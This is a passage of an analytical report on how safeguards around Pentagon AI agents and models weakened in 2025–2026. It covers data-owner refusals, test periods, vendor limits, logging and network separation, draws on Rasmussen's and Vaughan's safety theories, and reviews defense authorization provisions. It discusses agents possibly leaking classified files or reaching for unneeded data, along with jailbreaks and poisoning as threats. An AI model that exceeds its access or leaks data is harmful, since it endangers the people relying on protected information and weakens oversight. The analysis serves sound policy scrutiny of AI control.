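| Statutory limits | No: the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them | No | No public case | Yes, though the Pentagon can shrink the offices that apply them |

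The dates do not put the safeguards in a clear order. The NGC2 prototype lacked access limits and logs in September 2025, four months before Hegseth's AI strategy. Hegseth then weakened data owners' ability to refuse, the testing period and vendors' limits on use all at once, in a single memo. A more useful question is which safeguards gave way most easily and which survived the same pressure.

On GenAI.mil, the review of individual agents disappeared because there were far more agents than people to check them, although nobody appears to have waived it.

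### Law, measurement and who bears the loss

One explanation is that a safeguard weakens early if it rests on department policy rather than law, officials measure the delay it causes but not the harm it prevents, and the official who waives it does not bear the loss if something goes wrong.

The data owner's power to refuse access meets all three conditions. It rested on department policy, which Hegseth could change with a memo. His memo measures the delay a refusal causes but not what the refusal protects. If the research under secretary overrules a Navy command, a leak of the command's fuel records would endanger the Navy's ships.

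The 30-day target fits the first two conditions, since Hegseth set it and it measures days rather than flaws found in testing. But the authorizing official who approves a model is still accountable for a breach, which may be one reason ChatGPT spent months in testing despite the target. Lieutenant General Stanton, who insists that operators understand an agent before he allows it on the Pentagon's networks, would also be accountable for a failure there.

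The aftermath of Manning's leak supports the condition about losses. It was the State Department, whose cables WikiLeaks published, that cut the connection to the military's Secret network.

Policy gives little protection because a president can rescind it without Congress, unlike a statute. Trump rescinded all of Biden's 2024 framework with one signature.

### Drift towards an accident

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone deciding that it should. He pictured its daily work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary. People notice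 costs and workload every day, but they may not see the accident boundary until they have crossed it. Rasmussen added that layers of protection can hide this drift, because breaking one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

Rasmussen's point about layers applies closely to the brigade's supply agent. A Navy command might release its complete fuel records because it trusts the platform to filter them. The Army's reviewers might pass the agent's code because they expect the brigade to limit its permissions. The logistics officer might then grant it broad access because the reviewers passed it. Each acts reasonably if the others' safeguards work, and nothing goes visibly wrong until all the safeguards are weak. If he is right, the number of safeguards that weaken at once matters more than which one weakens first.

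Besides its monthly speed rankings, the Pentagon applies pressure for efficiency through Hegseth's memo. A clause quoted by Courtney requires officials to review the resources of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. A commander who leaves an agent out of an exercise because it is not ready may therefore lose funding. Rasmussen thought organisations should make the accident boundary visible to the people working near it. For agents, that could mean telling each command how often its agents asked for files they did not need.

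The model describes GenAI.mil well, because risk there builds up from thousands of small choices about what to upload and whom to share it with. It describes the January memo less well, because Hegseth weakened the data owner's power to refuse by open order, with stated reasons, rather than by drift.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. As more shuttles came back safely, they accepted more damage as normal. The night before the final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals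 from working, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing terrible has happened yet.

Army Cyber Command's plan to gradually loosen the guardrails on its agents could be the start of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described, or it could be the sensible learning that the allied cyber agencies recommend. The two would look the same from outside for a long time. It would help to know whether the command has decided in advance what behavior would make it tighten the limits again, and whether it looks for near misses. NASA's engineers had damaged seals to examine after a flight, but an agent on a platform without logs leaves nothing to examine.

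There is no public evidence that normalization of deviance has happened with the Pentagon's agents. Vaughan's account requires a series of warnings that people learn to live with, but NGC2 produced only one, and the Army says it made fixes afterward. More memos like Chiulli's, each followed by a larger deployment, would be much better evidence.

### Cases that do not fit

Network separation is some evidence against the idea that safeguards set by policy weaken before those set by law. Much of the separation rests on departmental instructions and DISA's guides, which the Pentagon could rewrite. Officials have kept it even though it slows people down, since an agent on an unclassified network cannot use a Secret report.

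Congress created the Pentagon's test office by statute, so Hegseth could not abolish it. But the statute did not guarantee its staffing, and he could cut its staff by about half. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Vendor use limits also fit the explanation poorly. They came from contracts, and nobody said they delayed deployment. Hegseth objected to a company having a say in how the military uses its tools. Removing the limits slowed the Pentagon down, because it then spent more than six months moving classified work off Claude.

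One safeguard became stronger. Army officials say they now assess every outside application before it enters NGC2's operational environment, which they did not do for the 2025 prototype. The program grew quickly during the same period, so pressure for speed does not always weaken checks. In this case, an official had put the problem in writing, which made it hard for his superiors to ignore.

Effort may explain more of the table than law does. Separate networks stay separate by default, and connecting them takes equipment and approvals. Testing a model, reading a log or reviewing a new agent takes work every time. People under a deadline are more likely to skip a task than to take on an extra one. The NGC2 prototype fits this explanation, because engineers had to build access limits and logs before the network could have them. So does the rule on data, because Hegseth required paperwork only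 for refusals.

Vendor limits are also an exception here, because removing them took a court fight. The secretary made a deliberate political decision to remove them, which a theory about drift or convenience probably should not be expected to predict.

### What Congress fixed in the fiscal 2026 act

Congress sets much of the Pentagon's policy through an annual defense authorization act. Trump signed the one for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued his AI strategy. Its main safeguards for AI appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026):

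- Section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all the department's AI. It must address jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) and unauthorized access.
- Section 1513 requires physical and cyber security standards for the AI that the department buys.
- Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including standards for performance, testing and security.
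- Section 1534 creates a task force to build sandboxes and set common requirements for them.
- Section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a certification.
- Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to have policies on testing standards for common uses of AI, and addresses the use of public models in classified settings.

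Most of these sections require officials to write rules but leave the content to them. Hegseth cannot waive the duty to have a security policy for AI, but his staff can decide how many attacks a model must withstand and lower the number later. The Barrier Removal Board might argue that a particular test in the policy is a non-statutory requirement, because Congress asked for a policy but not for that test.

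The section on red teams is firmer because it protects something that already exists and makes the secretary go to Congress before removing it. Another section bans AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The secretary may waive that ban case by case, but only for purposes Congress chose, such as research or counterterrorism.

The same act also requires speed. Section 1521 requires mandatory timelines for accrediting cloud-hosted systems, and those timelines bind Hegseth too. A legal requirement can therefore put pressure on a safeguard as well as protect one. Courtney complains that program managers have to satisfy both the memo and the act without instructions from their own services on how to do it.

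The act's compromise text also called for a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to consider whether people will be able to override future systems, and its report is due by January 31, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

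### The fiscal 2027 bill in early December

Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act by December 5, 2026. The House approved its version 216 to 212 on July 22. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed eight days earlier (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a step towards attaching the defense bill to a measure that would keep the government open after December 11. He said the text could come out that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Until the text is released, only the summer drafts are public, and negotiators may have changed or dropped any provision in them.

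Section 1622 of the draft U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would speed up accreditation. It would require one standard procedure for the whole department by October 2027. The services could not add requirements without written approval from the Pentagon's chief information officer. Systems would by default rely on the controls they inherit from a shared platform. An authorizing official who wanted to check those controls independently would first have to write down a specific technical or mission reason.

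This resembles Hegseth's rule on data, because the person who wants to be careful has to justify it. That is often fair, and the draft also calls for a common platform where officials could find one another's files. But an official may suspect that a shared login system works badly with agents and have no specific reason to give until somebody tests it. Limits on a particular agent's access would usually not be inherited, so officials could still examine those without asking.

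Senators also want the Pentagon to report every year on how average accreditation times have changed. They ask for ideas to reduce the burden further "without reducing security outcomes", but section 1622 does not require anyone to measure those outcomes. Another section would keep reservists' unused network accounts open for at least 180 days, including accounts on Secret networks. Similarly, auditors would count how many reservists had to restore their accounts, but the section does not require them to count how often somebody misused an idle one.

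Section 1624 affects network separation, the safeguard that has held up best. It covers cross-domain solutions, the controlled gateways that pass selected data between networks with different classification levels. The Pentagon would have to shorten approvals for these gateways by removing steps that add no "priority security benefit". It would also have to consider letting operators change a gateway within agreed limits without a new approval. Quick approval makes sense for small changes, and the draft would keep full review for high-risk ones. But agents make it harder to tell the two apart, because allowing one more type of file through a gateway may look like a small change, yet it could give an agent on the Secret side a large new supply of text written by outsiders.

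In its summary of the bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee says the Pentagon would build a department-wide system for using agents "at scale and speed" and write security standards for them. If the system comes before the standards, the Pentagon will repeat what happened on GenAI.mil. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that another Senate provision would change contract rules to prevent companies from disclosing government data without authorization or training commercial models on it.

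Senators would also write into law the review of autonomous weapons that Directive 3000.09 now requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would restore in statute something close to one of the nine prohibitions Trump rescinded. Liang notes that the test office would have to ensure that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. That would give more work to an office whose funding the Pentagon wants to cut.

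The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. It calls for a framework for deploying AI rapidly on department-wide platforms and a review of policy on autonomous weapons. But it also provides for a program to report, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate draft provides for a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, but this is part of its rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, so it might not cover office agents.

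Incident reporting may be the most valuable safeguard in either draft. If the Pentagon counted near misses as carefully as it counts days of delay, officials could see what a test or a refusal prevents. They could also justify dropping any check that never catches anything, which supporters of faster adoption should welcome.

### What the hidden record could change

The public record shows some weaknesses better than others. Hegseth published his memo, so anyone can read which rules he relaxed. The gaps in NGC2 became known because a reporter obtained an internal document. If an agent had leaked classified files, the Pentagon would probably classify the investigation. The public record of failures would therefore look almost empty whether agents on Secret networks had leaked files several times or never.

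The missing documents could show that the safeguards are stronger or weaker than they now appear. The Barrier Removal Board may have spent the year removing hiring rules and duplicate forms, or it may have waived the checks that keep agents away from restricted files. The classified annex to NSPM-11 could contain strict limits on agents that its critics have not seen.

Eight cases are also very few for an explanation with three conditions, especially as three of the cases come from one memo. Someone who already knows how the cases turned out can usually find conditions that fit them. Still, the record supports the rough conclusion that safeguards that rest on policy and need repeated effort have weakened more than network separation and statutory limits. It does not support a ranking within the first group, such as a claim that access limits weaken before logs.

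The gateways between networks may provide a new case, which would be a fairer test than the old ones. They rest largely on policy, and the Senate draft would require the Pentagon to report how long their approvals take. If safeguards weaken first because they rest on policy and their delays are measured, officials would probably loosen the gateways fairly soon. If effort matters more, the networks would probably stay separate until software makes moving data between them as easy as leaving it in place.
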